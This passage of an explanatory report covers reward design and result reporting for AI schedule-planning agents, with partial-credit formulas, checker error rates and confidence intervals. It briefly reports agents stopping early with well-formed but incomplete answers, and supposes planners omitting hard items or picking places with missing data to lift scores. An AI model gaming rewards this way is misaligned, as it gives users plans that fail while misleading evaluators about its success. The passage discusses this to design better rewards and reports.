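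Rewarding only full success was never the best choice, but it was always within about three points of the best. Imitation probably explains why it worked so well. Each request had eight attempts. If all requests were equally hard, about 44% of these groups of eight would contain at least one success at a success rate of 6.9%, and about 83% would at 19.7%. Before imitation, the largest model succeeded on 0.1% of requests, so fewer than 1% of groups would have contained a success to learn from.

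*Planner-R1* (2025) writes the staged reward as a single formula:

reward = format × (λ₁·C + λ₂·H + λ₃·C_all + λ₄·H_all + λ₅·pass)

C and H are the shares of commonsense and hard constraints that the plan meets. C_all is 1 if the plan meets every commonsense constraint, H_all is 1 if it meets every hard constraint, and pass is 1 if it meets every constraint of both kinds. Otherwise, each is 0. Training starts with every λ set to 1 and ends with only λ₅ above zero, so a plan can earn partial credit early in training but not at the end.

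Partial credit may not need to be very detailed. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), a pass-or-fail reward made an agent worse in four of five training runs, while partial credit improved it in four of five. A reward with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of partial credit's advantage over pass-or-fail.

Detailed rewards can also have side effects. Wu and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of general knowledge questions. The largest model averaged 41.9% after imitation training. Its average fell to 36.7% after training with the most detailed reward, but rose to 42.9% when the reward gave credit for whole groups of rules. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) warns that partial credit can reward incomplete answers, and reports that agents sometimes stopped early with well-formed answers that had parts missing. A travel planner could learn to leave out whatever is hard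 to schedule, so the reward should also check that the plan contains everything requested.

The feasibility rate should be the main reported score because only it measures how often a plan will work for a user. Partial scores should be reported beside it or used in the training reward.

### What a report should state

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found limitations in how all ten reported results. A report of a schedule planner's score needs at least six pieces of information, shown here for a hypothetical test.

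| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Constraints covered | The checker tests slots, opening hours, visit lengths, travel times and budget, but not step-free access |
| Denominators | 300 solvable and 100 impossible requests, with separate scores |
| Unknown results | Of the 300 solvable requests, 150 plans passed, 120 failed and 30 were unknown |
| Checker error rates | It passed 10 of 200 invalid plans and failed 4 of 100 valid ones |
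| Attempts allowed | One plan per request, with no feedback from the checker |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 44% to 56% for the 50% pass rate, from a single run |

The pass rate is 50% if none of the 30 plans with unknown results would pass and 60% if all of them would. Leaving them out gives 150 out of 270, or 56%, but then a planner could raise its score by choosing places with missing data. It is safer to report 50% as confirmed and 60% as the upper limit.

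The number of attempts should include plans the system discarded before submitting one. The report should also say whether the system revised its plans using the same checker that produced the score.

A confidence interval can mislead if its formula doesn't suit the data. Qi and colleagues give a reasonable interval of 41.9% to 50.4% for GPT-5.6's 46.2%. But Nova Pro had no perfect plans on 533 tasks, and the same formula gives it an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval for Nova Pro is 0% to 0.7%.

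Neither interval covers variation between runs. Qi and colleagues ran each agent once and advise readers to treat a difference of one or two tasks as a tie.
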